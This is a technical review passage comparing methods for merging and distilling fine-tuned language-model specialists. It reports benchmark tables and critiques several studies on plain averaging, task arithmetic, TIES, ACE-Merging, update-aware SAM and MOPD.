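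Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Merging*, derive a condition under which plain averaging is the best choice. They treat each layer as a matrix W that multiplies an input x, and look for the merged matrix whose outputs are closest to those of each specialist on its own task. Let Cᵢ be the average of xxᵀ for task i, which records the directions in which that task's inputs are large. The best merged matrix is

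W_merged = (Σ WᵢCᵢ)(Σ Cᵢ)⁻¹

This has the same form as the Fisher merge and gives each specialist more influence over the directions its own task uses. When Cᵢ is the same for every task, it cancels and leaves the plain average, so plain averaging should work best when each layer receives similar inputs from every domain. The formula doesn't require inputs to be equally large in all directions, although Xu and colleagues say this is also necessary. ACE-Merging estimates Cᵢ from the weight changes alone, then adds corrections for specialists whose changes differ greatly in size.

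The merging method made a large difference for small, older models. In a test with eight language-understanding specialists of RoBERTa-Base, a 2019 model, the starting checkpoint reached 42% of the specialists' score, plain averaging 53%, task arithmetic 68% and ACE-Merging 90%. In a test with seven specialists of GPT-2, the specialists had a mean score of 82.0, while plain averaging scored 56.1, task arithmetic 70.0 and ACE-Merging 74.1.

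Elaborate methods did much worse on an unplanned mix of models from the internet. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, took four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and collected 12 public fine-tuned versions of each. These included medical and financial models and one for controlling smart homes. They merged randomly chosen sets of 2 to 12 versions and tested the results on 16 general benchmarks. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the starting checkpoint, in percentage points:

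| Method | 2 models | 6 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

The individual fine-tuned models were 1.11 points worse than the starting checkpoint on average, but merging them with task arithmetic gave a small gain over that checkpoint. Task arithmetic beat the starting checkpoint in every merge of six or more models. The formula in the paper adds all the weight changes at full size, but the discussion describes the method as effectively averaging them. If the experiments did average the changes, the most reliable method in the study was plain linear merging.

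TIES and Model Stock barely changed the model. Model Stock pulls the average back towards the starting checkpoint when the fine-tuned models' weights have moved in different directions, and Hitit and colleagues scaled the TIES changes to a tenth of their size. TSV-Merge and Iso-C, which split the weight changes into their main directions and rebalance those directions, moved the weights several times further than task arithmetic did, and the merged models lost general ability.

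Hitit and colleagues also report that task arithmetic beat the best individual fine-tuned model for three of the four starting checkpoints. This result is doubtful because the same table shows 75% of the individual Qwen3 4B models beating the supposed best one. The study measures general ability, so it provides little evidence about how much specialist skill survives merging.

Task arithmetic can be clearly better than linear merging at preserving a broad skill from one of the merged models. When Valero and colleagues merged language specialists with the instruction-tuned Qwen3 8B, linear merging lowered the average instruction-following score from 71.3 to 58.2. Task arithmetic scored 72.7, though it was two points worse than linear merging on multiple-choice tests. With Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods scored within a point of each other on both kinds of test. A merged model can also do well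 on multiple-choice tests and still be broken. A fourth method, Breadcrumbs, which removes the smallest and largest changes, nearly matched linear merging on those tests but often failed at translation. With the Llama merge, its translations into Galician had a BLEU score of 0.19, against 28.91 for linear merging.

Plain averaging also takes the least work because it needs no tuning. He and colleagues searched 30 combinations of settings for both TIES and DARE, and 10 for task arithmetic. They suggest starting with the plain average and trying other methods only if suitable data is available.

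### Length of specialist training

Training a specialist for longer can improve its own scores while making the merge worse. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues found this with T5, a family of language models from 2019 (*From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, 2025). Between 256 and 2,048 training steps, the specialists' average accuracy rose from 78.2% to 81.9%, but the accuracy of every kind of merge fell by at least 2.4%. In image models, the specialists improved by 1.6 points over the same interval, while task arithmetic, TIES and DARE merges lost about 3%. For T5 models with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters, the best merges all used specialists trained for an intermediate number of steps.

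Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, repeated the test on newer models. They trained specialists in mathematics, code, instruction-following, multilingual tasks and safety from Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters, using 10,000 examples for each specialist. They first found the number of training steps that gave the lowest loss on held-out data, then saved checkpoints from 25% to 500% of that number. They kept the learning rate constant so that the specialists would keep changing and eventually overfit.

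Plain averaging worked best with undertrained specialists. When specialists were trained for five times the optimal length, its average score over the four domains other than safety fell by 14 to 23 points. TIES worked best with specialists trained for about 1.5 to 5 times the optimal length. DARE combined with TIES varied less with training length but also slightly favoured long training. Task arithmetic and greedy soup, which can leave out specialists that don't help, fell in between.

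Mathematics is the most informative domain because it is the only one where the specialists clearly beat the starting checkpoint at all three sizes. Each cell gives the score for specialists trained to their optimum, followed by the best score at any training length, with that length in brackets.

| Model or method | 0.8B | 2B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 10.5 | 21.8 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics specialist at its optimum | 38.2 | 52.9 | 78.0 |
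| Plain average | 8.0; 16.8 (0.25×) | not reliable; 43.6 (0.25×) | 45.6; 64.8 (0.25×) |
| Task arithmetic | 24.3; 28.6 (0.25×) | 32.9; 43.1 (0.25×) | 66.4; 74.1 (0.25×) |
| TIES | 18.2; 22.9 (2×) | 28.6; 30.7 (3×) | 54.9; 66.7 (3×) |
| DARE with TIES | 16.5; 18.0 (3×) | 27.7; 30.0 (2×) | 60.3; 63.6 (3×) |
| Greedy soup | 7.9; 12.6 (0.25×) | 28.9; 50.0 (2×) | 65.4; 66.0 (2×) |

The unreliable entry comes from the 2B model's row, which repeats the 0.8B results exactly, apparently by mistake. At 4B, the model made by plainly averaging specialists trained to their optimum scored 16 points below the starting checkpoint in mathematics. When the specialists were trained five times as long, the averaged model scored only 20.3.

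Kozodoi and colleagues recommend training specialists past their optimum and merging them with TIES or with DARE combined with TIES. They say this gives the best merges at every size, but their scores don't support it. Averaging the best result in each of the four domains gives TIES 31.1 at 0.8B, 39.5 at 2B and 59.8 at 4B, compared with 30.9, 43.9 and 62.3 for task arithmetic. Even plain averaging beat TIES at 2B, with 40.5. These averages are optimistic because they combine results from different training lengths, and no single merged model achieved them.

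There are several explanations for why a better specialist can produce a worse merged model. Horoi and colleagues argue that late in training a specialist mostly memorises difficult examples, and that merging discards what it memorised. Kozodoi and colleagues hypothesise that overtrained specialists differ more from one another in ways unrelated to their skills, and that TIES removes much of this variation by trimming small and conflicting changes.

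The quadratic approximation suggests a related cause. Late in training, a specialist may keep moving in directions that barely improve its performance in its own domain. Moving twice as far in those directions gains it almost nothing but quadruples the damage to the other domains.

The two studies disagree about TIES and DARE, which gave worse results after long training in Horoi and colleagues' experiments. Kozodoi and colleagues cite their larger models and different training method as reasons. They trained adapters, which limit how the specialists can change because they store the change to each weight matrix as the product of two much smaller matrices. TIES may therefore not help in the same way when all of a specialist's parameters are trained for a long time.

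### Merge weights and distance between domains

Valero and colleagues also merged several languages at once, which shows what happens as each specialist's merge weight falls. They give each language a weight of 1 in the single-language merges and 0.25 in the four-language merges. These must be relative weights, since linear merging requires a total of 1. Most likely, the Basque specialist made up half of the first merge and an eighth of the second, with the instruction-tuned model making up half of both. The table gives scores on Basque multiple-choice tests:

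| Model | Base | Basque specialist | Instruction-tuned | Merge with Basque only | Merge with four languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.4 | 60.6 | 49.3 | 58.4 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.0 | 67.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 55.6 | 70.8 | 52.1 | 63.3 | 56.4 |

With four languages in the merge, most of the Basque improvement disappeared. Spanish scores hardly changed, because the base models were already good at Spanish and the Spanish specialists had improved little. A domain that the starting checkpoint lacks therefore needs a larger merge weight than one it already handles.

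In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, raising a language's weight tended to make instruction-following worse. Linear merges changed gradually, while task arithmetic typically collapsed at coefficients of 1.5 or more.

How far apart the domains are also matters. Xu and colleagues merged three specialists of a Llama 3 model, in mathematics, coding and multilingual question answering:

| Test | Specialist | Plain average | ACE-Merging |
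|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.0 | 73.6 | 69.8 |
| MathQA (mathematics, tested against the coding specialist) | 34.3 | 34.2 | 34.6 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 49.4 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Questions in Vietnamese | 42.2 | 32.7 | 37.7 |
| Questions in Chinese | 27.2 | 8.4 | 16.4 |

The plain average kept 99% of the mathematics specialist's score on GSM8K but only 31% of the Chinese specialist's score in Chinese. Mathematics and coding require overlapping reasoning skills, and nothing in the training of either specialist would preserve the changes that helped with Chinese. The comparison omits the starting checkpoint's scores, so some of the high retention in mathematics may be ability the model had before specialist training. ACE-Merging doubled the Chinese score but lowered the GSM8K score by four points.

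The distance between two subjects doesn't always predict how well their models merge. Hitit and colleagues combined mathematics and medicine models and found that the result did almost as well in each field as a merge of models from that field alone. They didn't compare it with the individual specialists, so the single-field merges may already have lost some skill. The conflict Zhong and colleagues found between mathematics and science arose even though both domains involved solving problems with the same code-running tool.

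### Training specialists to withstand merging

Zhong and colleagues' method, update-aware SAM (USA), prepares specialists for merging during training. It builds on sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which leads training towards regions where the loss stays low even if the weights move. For each update, SAM shifts the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This requires two gradient calculations per update.

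USA varies the size of the shift across parameters. It first trains each specialist normally for a short time and records how far every parameter moves. In later updates, it applies larger shifts to the parameters that moved most, with the largest going to the top 1% in each weight matrix. Merging is likely to displace these parameters most, so the method tries to make the specialist least sensitive to changes in them.

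Zhong and colleagues tested this by distilling specialists in mathematics, code and science into Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each specialist learned on-policy from its own 14-billion-parameter teacher. They then merged the specialists in pairs. The 1.7B results are averages over five runs:

| Domain tested | Merged with | Specialist alone | Plain average | Average after USA training | Distillation on mixed data |
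|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Code | 35.5 | 39.0 | 41.5 | 37.9 |
| Mathematics | Science | 35.5 | 32.8 | 38.8 | 33.7 |
| Code | Mathematics | 30.3 | 33.0 | 35.6 | 32.1 |
| Code | Science | 30.3 | 31.5 | 33.6 | 31.2 |
| Science | Mathematics | 48.4 | 45.4 | 53.5 | 47.0 |
| Science | Code | 48.4 | 50.1 | 52.8 | 49.2 |

USA raised the average merged score from 38.6 to 42.6 at 1.7B parameters and from 53.6 to 57.7 at 4B. With USA, merging mathematics and science produced a gain in both directions instead of a loss. When Zhong and colleagues applied USA to a single domain without merging, scores barely changed and sometimes fell slightly, so the method mainly helps by making specialists easier to combine.

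At 1.7B, ordinary SAM raised the average by 2.2 points, more than half of the total benefit. Giving the largest shifts to the parameters that had moved most added another 1.8 points. Assigning the shift sizes at random did worse than ordinary SAM, and giving the largest shifts to the parameters that had moved least did slightly worse than no SAM. These controls are good evidence that the most-changed parameters are the ones to protect.

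Plain averaging performed almost the same on average as distillation on mixed data at both sizes, and it beat TIES and DARE in all six directions. Distillation on mixed data also did worse than the single specialists when it combined mathematics and science, so averaging the weights wasn't the only cause of the conflict between those two subjects.

USA must be in place before specialist training begins, so it is unsuitable for finished checkpoints. Zhong and colleagues tested it with on-policy distillation, where most of the useful changes occur in a small share of the parameters. It may work less well with supervised fine-tuning, which usually changes more of the model.

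### Comparison with the quadratic account

The table compares the gain recovery calculated from the plain averages in these studies with the recovery predicted by the simplest quadratic formula, which depends only on the merge weight. The formula describes loss, not benchmark scores, so its predictions can match the calculated values only roughly.

| Merge | Merge weight | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
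| 8 image specialists, ViT-B/32 | 1/8 | 23% | 40% |
| 14 image specialists, ViT-B/32 | 1/14 | 14% | 21% |
| 20 image specialists, ViT-B/32 | 1/20 | 10% | 14% |
| 8 language-understanding specialists, RoBERTa-Base | 1/8 | 23% | 19% |
| Basque specialist and instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 1/2 | 75% | 83% |
| The same with four languages | 1/8 | 23% | 32% |
| Pairs of distilled specialists, Qwen3 1.7B and 4B | 1/2 | 75% | 74–124% |
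| Mathematics specialist among five, Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 1/5 | 36% | −9% |
| Mathematics specialist among five, Qwen 3.5 4B | 1/5 | 36% | −98% |

The formula correctly predicts that each specialist keeps less as the number of specialists grows. In Xu and colleagues' image results, the measured share is always above the prediction, which suggests that the specialists' changes partly overlap. An overlap of 0.32 would account for the 40% measured with eight specialists, but it would give 37% with 14 and 35% with 20, which is more than was measured. The tasks added later must therefore have had less in common with the others, or conflicted with them.

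The Basque results show how the other models in a merge can help or harm. The two Llama merges come close to the predictions. The corresponding figures are only 29% and −37% for Qwen3 8B, and 51% and 5% for Qwen3 14B. Instruction tuning had raised Llama's Basque score by two points but lowered the Qwen models' scores by seven and three. The instruction-tuned model made up half of each merge, so its effect on Basque carried over with its other skills. The alignment term in the quadratic formula describes this effect.

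In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, several merges recovered more than 100%, which is impossible if each specialist sits at the minimum of its loss. The theory behind USA can't explain these results, because lower curvature can reduce the damage from merging to zero but can't make a merge better than the specialist. Zhong and colleagues found that training on mathematics alone stopped helping early, even with more data, so the specialists may have stalled at points where weight changes from another domain could still lower the loss.

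The results from Kozodoi and colleagues fit worst. Plain averages became much worse as training continued, although uniformly longer task vectors shouldn't change the share of skill that survives. The specialists did drift apart, but the loss barrier between pairs stayed below 0.35 even at five times the optimal length.

Task arithmetic makes these results even harder to explain. It moves the model in the same direction as the plain average but, under the usual formula, at least two and a half times as far at the settings tested. If the loss were a quadratic bowl and moving as far as the plain average raised it above its starting value, moving further in that direction would raise it more. Yet at 4B, task arithmetic scored above the starting checkpoint in mathematics, while the plain average scored far below it.

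The way Kozodoi and colleagues averaged the adapters could explain this, but they don't specify which calculation they used. If they averaged each of the two small matrices separately and then multiplied the results, each specialist's own change would be scaled to 1/25 instead of 1/5, and the merge would no longer be linear because it would add 20 products that combine one specialist's matrix with another's. Repeating the test with averages of the full weight changes would show whether plain averaging is really so sensitive to training length.

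## Experiments comparing merging, joint reinforcement learning and distillation from specialists

Reinforcement learning in one domain usually changes a model's weights only slightly. For specialists trained this way, several studies find that merging, joint reinforcement learning and distillation reach similar average scores. But "merging" in these comparisons usually means task arithmetic, and a plain average of the same specialists loses most of what they gained. Specialists whose weights have changed more are harder to combine by any method.

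### Three methods applied to the same specialists

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, used reinforcement learning to train five specialists from each of two Qwen3 models, which had 4 and 8 billion parameters. The specialists covered mathematics, science, coding, instruction-following and tool use. For each model, they compared merging the specialists, training a generalist by reinforcement learning on a mix of the five datasets, and distilling the specialists into one student with MOPD. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks, with 32 sampled answers per question.

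| Model | 4B average | 4B gain recovery | 8B average | 8B gain recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 57.0 | 0% | 42.0 | 0% |
| Plain average | 58.7 | 25% | 43.9 | 16% |
| TIES | 61.7 | 69% | 49.0 | 59% |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.6 | 63.7 | 97% | 53.7 | 99% |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 62.3 | 77% | 54.6 | 107% |
| MOPD | 63.3 | 92% | 53.2 | 95% |
| Specialists | 63.9 | 100% | 53.8 | 100% |

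The average scores of the three main methods differ by at most 1.4 points, but the merge in that comparison is task arithmetic. Plain averaging does far worse, although it moves the model in the same direction, because it multiplies each task vector by 0.2 instead of 0.6. Most of its loss therefore comes from shrinking the task vectors, since interference between specialists would have grown with the larger multiplier. If the specialists had no effect on one another's domains, the quadratic formula would predict that 36% of the gain survives at 0.2 and 84% at 0.6. The measured share is lower than predicted at 0.2 and higher at 0.6, which can happen when benchmark scores don't follow the loss closely.

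Raising λ also made the 8B merge's answers longer. The average grew from 2,042 tokens at λ = 0.3 to 7,334 at λ = 1, and from about λ = 0.5 the merge wrote longer answers than the specialists. Qwen3-8B can either answer directly or reason at length first, and large values of λ made the merge reason at length in up to 66% of answers despite an instruction not to. Wu and colleagues chose λ = 0.6 to limit this. Some of the 8B merge's strength in mathematics may still come from longer answers.

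### Differences between domains

Differences of up to 8.6 points on a single benchmark are not visible in the averages. AIME is a mathematics competition, IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and BFCL tests tool use.

| Benchmark | Start | Specialist | Task arithmetic | Joint training | MOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, 8B | 19.0 | 39.2 | 41.4 | 45.7 | 37.1 |
| AIME 2026, 8B | 14.6 | 39.9 | 43.3 | 47.2 | 41.0 |
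| IFBench, 4B | 30.3 | 49.0 | 41.0 | 39.8 | 47.3 |
| IFBench, 8B | 25.9 | 42.8 | 37.0 | 37.9 | 42.8 |
| BFCL, 4B | 63.9 | 72.2 | 71.8 | 71.3 | 72.4 |

Merging and joint training both did well in mathematics and poorly in instruction-following. Wu and colleagues attribute this to how much training in one domain helps in another. At 4B, the mathematics specialist improved the science score by 4.6 points, almost as much as the science specialist did (5.0). Training in the other domains helped instruction-following little, and training in instruction-following lowered the tool-use score by 9.8 points. The task vectors followed a similar pattern. In a middle layer, the vectors for mathematics and science had a cosine similarity of 0.02 at 4B and 0.05 at 8B, while the similarity for every pair involving instruction-following or tool use was within 0.0023 of zero. All of these vectors are nearly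 at right angles, so the small differences in similarity are suggestive at best.

The joint run also provides rare direct evidence on whether generalists lose because they train on less specialised data. Instruction-following made up 19% of its mixture, so over 800 updates the generalist saw about 19,500 instruction prompts, half as many as the specialist saw in 300. When Wu and colleagues plotted IFBench scores against the number of instruction prompts instead of updates, the two learning curves nearly coincided, so the generalist was weaker in this domain because it had seen fewer relevant prompts. In mathematics, the 8B generalist beat the specialist with a third fewer mathematics prompts, because practice in other domains helped. Less specialised data is therefore a good explanation only in domains where the rest of the mixture doesn't help. It also doesn't apply to Hauzenberger and colleagues'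 generalist, which trained on as much data per domain as the specialists.

MOPD nearly matched the instruction specialist with only about 15,000 instruction prompts. A teacher gives feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning gives one reward per answer. But MOPD trains the student to match its teachers and doesn't reward it for surpassing them, which may be why it missed the extra mathematics gains.

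None of the three methods enabled the 4B model to solve problems it could not already solve. On AIME, they beat the starting checkpoint by 4.5 to 6.9 points with one attempt per problem, but the difference disappeared with 32 attempts. They preserved the specialists' reliability. They also did not measurably harm factual recall or reasoning over long documents, neither of which was part of the training.

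### A second comparison, and a mislabelled merge

In *To Mix or To Merge*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) studied the same five domains. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples, then trained each specialist from that checkpoint with 400 reinforcement learning updates. Their generalist had 1,000 updates on the mixed data. The average scores cover nine benchmarks.

| Model | Average | Gain recovery |
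|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 48.0 | 0% |
| Plain average | 53.7 | 47% |
| Task arithmetic | 60.2 | 100% |
| TIES | 61.0 | 107% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 60.5 | 103% |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 61.2 | 108% |
| MOPD | 61.6 | 111% |
| Specialists | 60.2 | 100% |

Plain averaging again recovered less than half of the gain, and every other method matched the specialists. Differences of a point among those methods mean little, because five of the nine benchmarks used only one answer per question. On one of those five, each question is worth 0.57 points, so seven questions make a difference of four points.

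Wang, Long and colleagues conclude that joint reinforcement learning matches separate training followed by merging while using 58.3% of the computing time. Their "merging" scores, however, come from distillation (MOPD), and the 58.3% counts distillation time as part of the separate approach. Joint training used 64% of the computing time of separate training followed by a weight merge, which takes almost no time itself.

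They also compared the two approaches using the same total number of updates and prompts, which is a more direct test of merging against training a generalist. The model merged from five specialists, each trained for 200 updates, averaged 57.0, while the generalist averaged 61.2 after 1,000 updates. The generalist scored higher on all nine benchmarks, including tool use, where it trained on fewer prompts than the specialist. The first-order theory predicts this result, but Hauzenberger and colleagues found the opposite. However, the generalist used more computing time. If halving the specialists' training halved their computing time, they used about 7,900 GPU-hours, compared with 10,051 for the joint run.

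The jointly trained generalist was much worse than the other models at judging whether its own reasoning supported a correct answer. It scored 58.1, compared with 83.3 for the starting checkpoint, 82.3 for the weight merge and 81.0 for the MOPD student. On instruction-following tasks, its score fell to 27.5. Wang, Long and colleagues used one wording of the judging prompt, so the drop may partly reflect how the generalist responded to that wording.

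### Distillation with better-tuned baselines

Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* that MOPD's reported advantage over simpler kinds of distillation comes largely from poorly tuned baselines. They used reinforcement learning to train specialists, starting from four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. One setting combined mathematics, instruction-following and database queries, and the other combined three agentic tasks: household chores in a text game, online shopping and database queries. They tuned the learning rate separately for every method. The first two columns give gain recovery averaged over the four models, and the last gives the average change, in points, on benchmarks outside the specialists' domains.

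| Method | Mixed domains | Three agentic tasks | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best merge | 97% | 88% | −2.7 |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 98% | 99% | −1.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 97% | 97% | −3.6 |
| The same, matching full token probabilities | 98% | 96% | −4.0 |
| MOPD | 97% | 97% | −2.5 |

Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers, the simplest form of distillation, matched MOPD in the specialists' own domains, though MOPD reduced performance slightly less in other domains. Fine-tuning was competitive because it used only the specialists' successful answers, which raised its gain recovery by 6.5 to 7 percentage points, and a well-chosen learning rate, which alone could change its validation score by up to 11.3 points. The best learning rates for the two offline methods were about five times those for the on-policy ones, so a shared rate would have put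 one group at a disadvantage.

Merging did almost as well on average, but the row shows the best of eleven merging methods, with the scaling and other settings chosen on validation data, so it is weak evidence about plain averaging. Results for individual merges ranged from 78% to 102%. Larger models merged better, with 99% recovery at 8 billion parameters and 87% at 1.7 billion. Merging also recovered less in the agentic setting, which Xie and colleagues attribute to overlapping skills. This explanation does not fit well with the two earlier studies, in which related domains tended to help one another, or with the 8B model's 99% recovery in both settings.

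Xie and colleagues also revisited four published comparisons, including Gao and colleagues' Open-MOPD, which reported 25.7 for supervised fine-tuning and 31.2 for distillation. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned on filtered answers from the specialists, they reached 32.1, against 32.6 for on-policy distillation. However, the 25.7 in Open-MOPD is the score of the starting checkpoint, which had never seen the specialists' answers. The new result is good evidence that offline distillation can work on these specialists, but it doesn't correct an unfair comparison in the original paper. Xie and colleagues chose their training settings on the same benchmarks they reported, and fine-tuning was still 2.6 points behind on-policy distillation in instruction-following.

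### Specialists that have moved further

Liang and colleagues argue that most studies understate how hard the problem is in industry because they use specialists trained only with reinforcement learning. They instead trained six specialists from an internal version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, using large-scale supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Plain averaging recovered 24.1% of the gain, plain MOPD 30.0% and TIES 42.3%. The best earlier method they tested, an MOPD variant that also starts from a merge, recovered 79.8%, and their full recipe recovered 97.0%.

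They judge how compatible a teacher and student are by the overlap between their predictions. At each position in the student's answer, they list the 32 tokens that each model considers most likely and calculate what share the two lists have in common. When the overlap is low, the teacher favours continuations that the student barely considers, so its feedback is hard to learn from. The recipe tries to raise the overlap first and then to train on prompts where the student has something to learn:

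1. **Average.** Average the starting checkpoint and the six specialists, with a merge weight of one seventh each. This raised the overlap by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, depending on the domain.
2. **Select prompts.** Keep the prompts that a specialist answers correctly and the starting checkpoint doesn't. For open-ended tasks, keep those with the largest gap in score. Set aside some prompts that the starting checkpoint already solves.
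3. **Distil.** Starting from the average, train the student on its own answers for 164 updates, with each specialist supervising its own domain. A frozen copy of the average supervises the prompts set aside in step 2 and limits drift. Every teacher has equal weight, however long its answers are.
4. **Replay errors.** After the first quarter of training, bring back prompts that the student failed, and have it answer them afresh until it succeeds.
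5. **Merge again.** Find any capability that has recovered less than half of its gain on validation data, and average the student with that specialist.
6. **Refine.** Distil for 10 more updates. The lagging specialist teaches its own domain, along with any other specialist whose overlap has fallen below 80%. A frozen copy of the student from the end of step 4 teaches the remaining domains.

In the main experiment, only general reasoning lagged after step 4. Averaging the student with the reasoning specialist raised the student's overlap with that specialist from 77% to 86%, but lowered its overlap with the domain-reasoning specialist from 85% to 78%, so the domain-reasoning specialist was used as a teacher again too. The final steps raised general reasoning from 96.9% to 99.6% of the reasoning specialist's score, but lowered domain reasoning and business understanding by about a point each.

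### Uneven recovery under plain averaging

This experiment shows how far the two measures of surviving skill can diverge. The averaged model scored 70.96 against the specialists' 73.67, a score retention of 96%. The starting checkpoint scored 70.10, which is already 95%. Individual capabilities diverged even more:

| Capability | Start | Specialist | Plain average | Score retention | Gain recovery | Gain recovery, full recipe |
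|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business understanding | 76.94 | 81.33 | 80.21 | 99% | 74% | 90% |
| Perception | 59.30 | 61.63 | 60.11 | 98% | 35% | 155% |
| Instruction following | 71.70 | 75.73 | 73.04 | 96% | 33% | 97% |
| Domain reasoning | 64.50 | 69.57 | 66.07 | 95% | 31% | 85% |
| General reasoning | 75.26 | 79.22 | 74.40 | 94% | −22% | 92% |
| Agentic business tasks | 72.90 | 74.56 | 71.94 | 96% | −58% | 84% |
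| Average score | 70.10 | 73.67 | 70.96 | 96% | 24% | 97% |

Averaging made the model worse than the starting checkpoint at agentic tasks and general reasoning, even though score retention never fell below 94%. The recipe's 97.0% is an average raised by perception, where the student beat the perception specialist by more than a point. Across the other five capabilities, the recipe recovered 90%.

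The simple quadratic formula predicts 27% recovery at a merge weight of one seventh, close to the overall 24%. The agreement is a coincidence of averaging, since recovery for individual capabilities ranges from −58% to 74%. To find out why capabilities differ, Liang and colleagues moved the weights gradually from the starting checkpoint towards each specialist. Business understanding improved mostly near the start of the path, as the quadratic formula predicts. General reasoning and agentic tasks improved little, or got worse, until the weights were close to the specialist. For those two skills, a merge at a small weight would lose nearly all of the specialist's improvement even without interference.

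### Merging as a starting point for distillation

A merge that performs poorly as a finished model can still be a good starting point for distillation. In Liang and colleagues' ablations, which stop before the second merge, starting distillation from the averaged weights recovered 91.3% of the gain. The same training recovered 71.4% from the original checkpoint and 75.1% after fine-tuning on the specialists' answers. Starting from a TIES merge recovered 86.7%, even though that merge scored better than the average before distillation.

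The choice of prompts mattered almost as much. With random prompts, the student matched the specialists' predictions more closely, but gain recovery fell to 77.4%, probably because the student already agreed with the specialists on most of those prompts and had little to learn. A falling distillation loss is therefore a poor guide to how much skill the student has acquired.

The ablation scores need an independent rerun, because the reported results are more regular than separate measurements should be. The model trained on random prompts and the model trained with feedback on single tokens have identical scores, to two decimal places, in four of the six capabilities. The same is true of the model with a doubled weight on the frozen average and the model with a doubled batch size. In the main results, task arithmetic beats plain averaging by 0.46 or 0.47 points in every capability.

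An experiment with public models and data gives some independent support for the recipe. Liang and colleagues started from a version of Qwen3-4B-Base fine-tuned on reasoning examples. From it they trained medical, legal and tool-use specialists with supervised fine-tuning, and finance and instruction-following specialists with reinforcement learning. Plain averaging recovered 26% of the gain and plain MOPD recovered 71%. The earlier method that starts from a merge recovered 94%, and the full recipe, which also starts from a merge, recovered 97.5%. The average scores of these last two differ by less than a point.

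Merging before distillation doesn't always help. In the same experiment, averaging lowered the student's overlap with the finance specialist from 84.1% to 83.3%. Liang and colleagues recommend measuring the overlap with and without the merge before choosing a starting point. When specialists stay close to their starting checkpoint, distillation after a well-scaled merge may add little or even do damage, as Liu and colleagues found with Gao and colleagues' specialists.

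### Merging layer by layer from the specialists' own answers

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, replace the training with a calculation for each layer. Despite the name, the result is a form of merging. In each layer, they look for the matrix W whose outputs are closest to those of each specialist on that specialist's own inputs x:

minimise over W: Σ wᵢ E‖Wx − Wᵢx‖²

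Here Wᵢ is specialist i's matrix, wᵢ is the weight given to its domain, and E is an average over the inputs that the layer receives while the specialist processes its own answers. This is an ordinary least-squares problem. Its exact solution is the formula that Xu and colleagues use in ACE-Merging, with each domain's input statistics multiplied by wᵢ. Yang and colleagues measure those statistics instead of estimating them from the weight changes. Specialists can conflict only in directions that their inputs share, so if their inputs lie in completely separate directions, the merged layer reproduces every specialist exactly.

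In practice, each specialist answers 256 training problems and then reads its acceptable answers once, while the program records the statistics. Yang and colleagues tested this on Olmo 3 7B with a mathematics and a code specialist, both trained by reinforcement learning directly from the pre-trained model:

| Benchmark | Start | Mathematics specialist | Code specialist | Merge | Gain recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
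| MATH-500 | 63.4 | 91.8 | 85.6 | 90.8 | 96% |
| OlympiadBench | 33.4 | 68.7 | 62.5 | 69.4 | 102% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 100% |
| AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 43.3 | 30.0 | 38.3 | 85% |
| HMMT 2025 | 8.3 | 30.8 | 15.0 | 27.5 | 85% |
| HumanEval+ | 45.7 | 71.3 | 86.0 | 84.1 | 95% |
| MBPP+ | 44.2 | 62.4 | 69.3 | 67.5 | 93% |

The merged model recovers a large share of the specialists' gains partly because the specialists learned much of the same thing. On MATH-500, the code specialist achieves 78% of the mathematics specialist's improvement without any mathematics training. The two specialists differ more on AIME 2025, where the merged model closes 62% of the gap between them.

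The main claim is that a few bad answers can spoil the merge. Of the mathematics specialist's 256 answers, 19 repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. These were 7% of the answers but about 23% of the tokens, so they strongly influenced the statistics. With all answers included, the merge scored 34.2 on AIME 2025, the same as task arithmetic with every change added in full. Removing the repetitive answers raised the score to 40.0, compared with 39.2 for the specialist in the same number format. The score stayed at 40.0 when Yang and colleagues also dropped incorrect answers. The benefit of filtering is plausible but unproven, because AIME has only 30 problems a year and the 95% interval for the improvement from dropping both kinds of answers ran from −1.7 to +13.3 points.

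On MATH-500 and the code benchmarks, task arithmetic did as well as the layer-by-layer method. Yang and colleagues didn't train a distilled student for comparison, so their results don't show that the calculation can replace distillation. They also tested only two specialists. With more domains, the inputs would probably overlap more.

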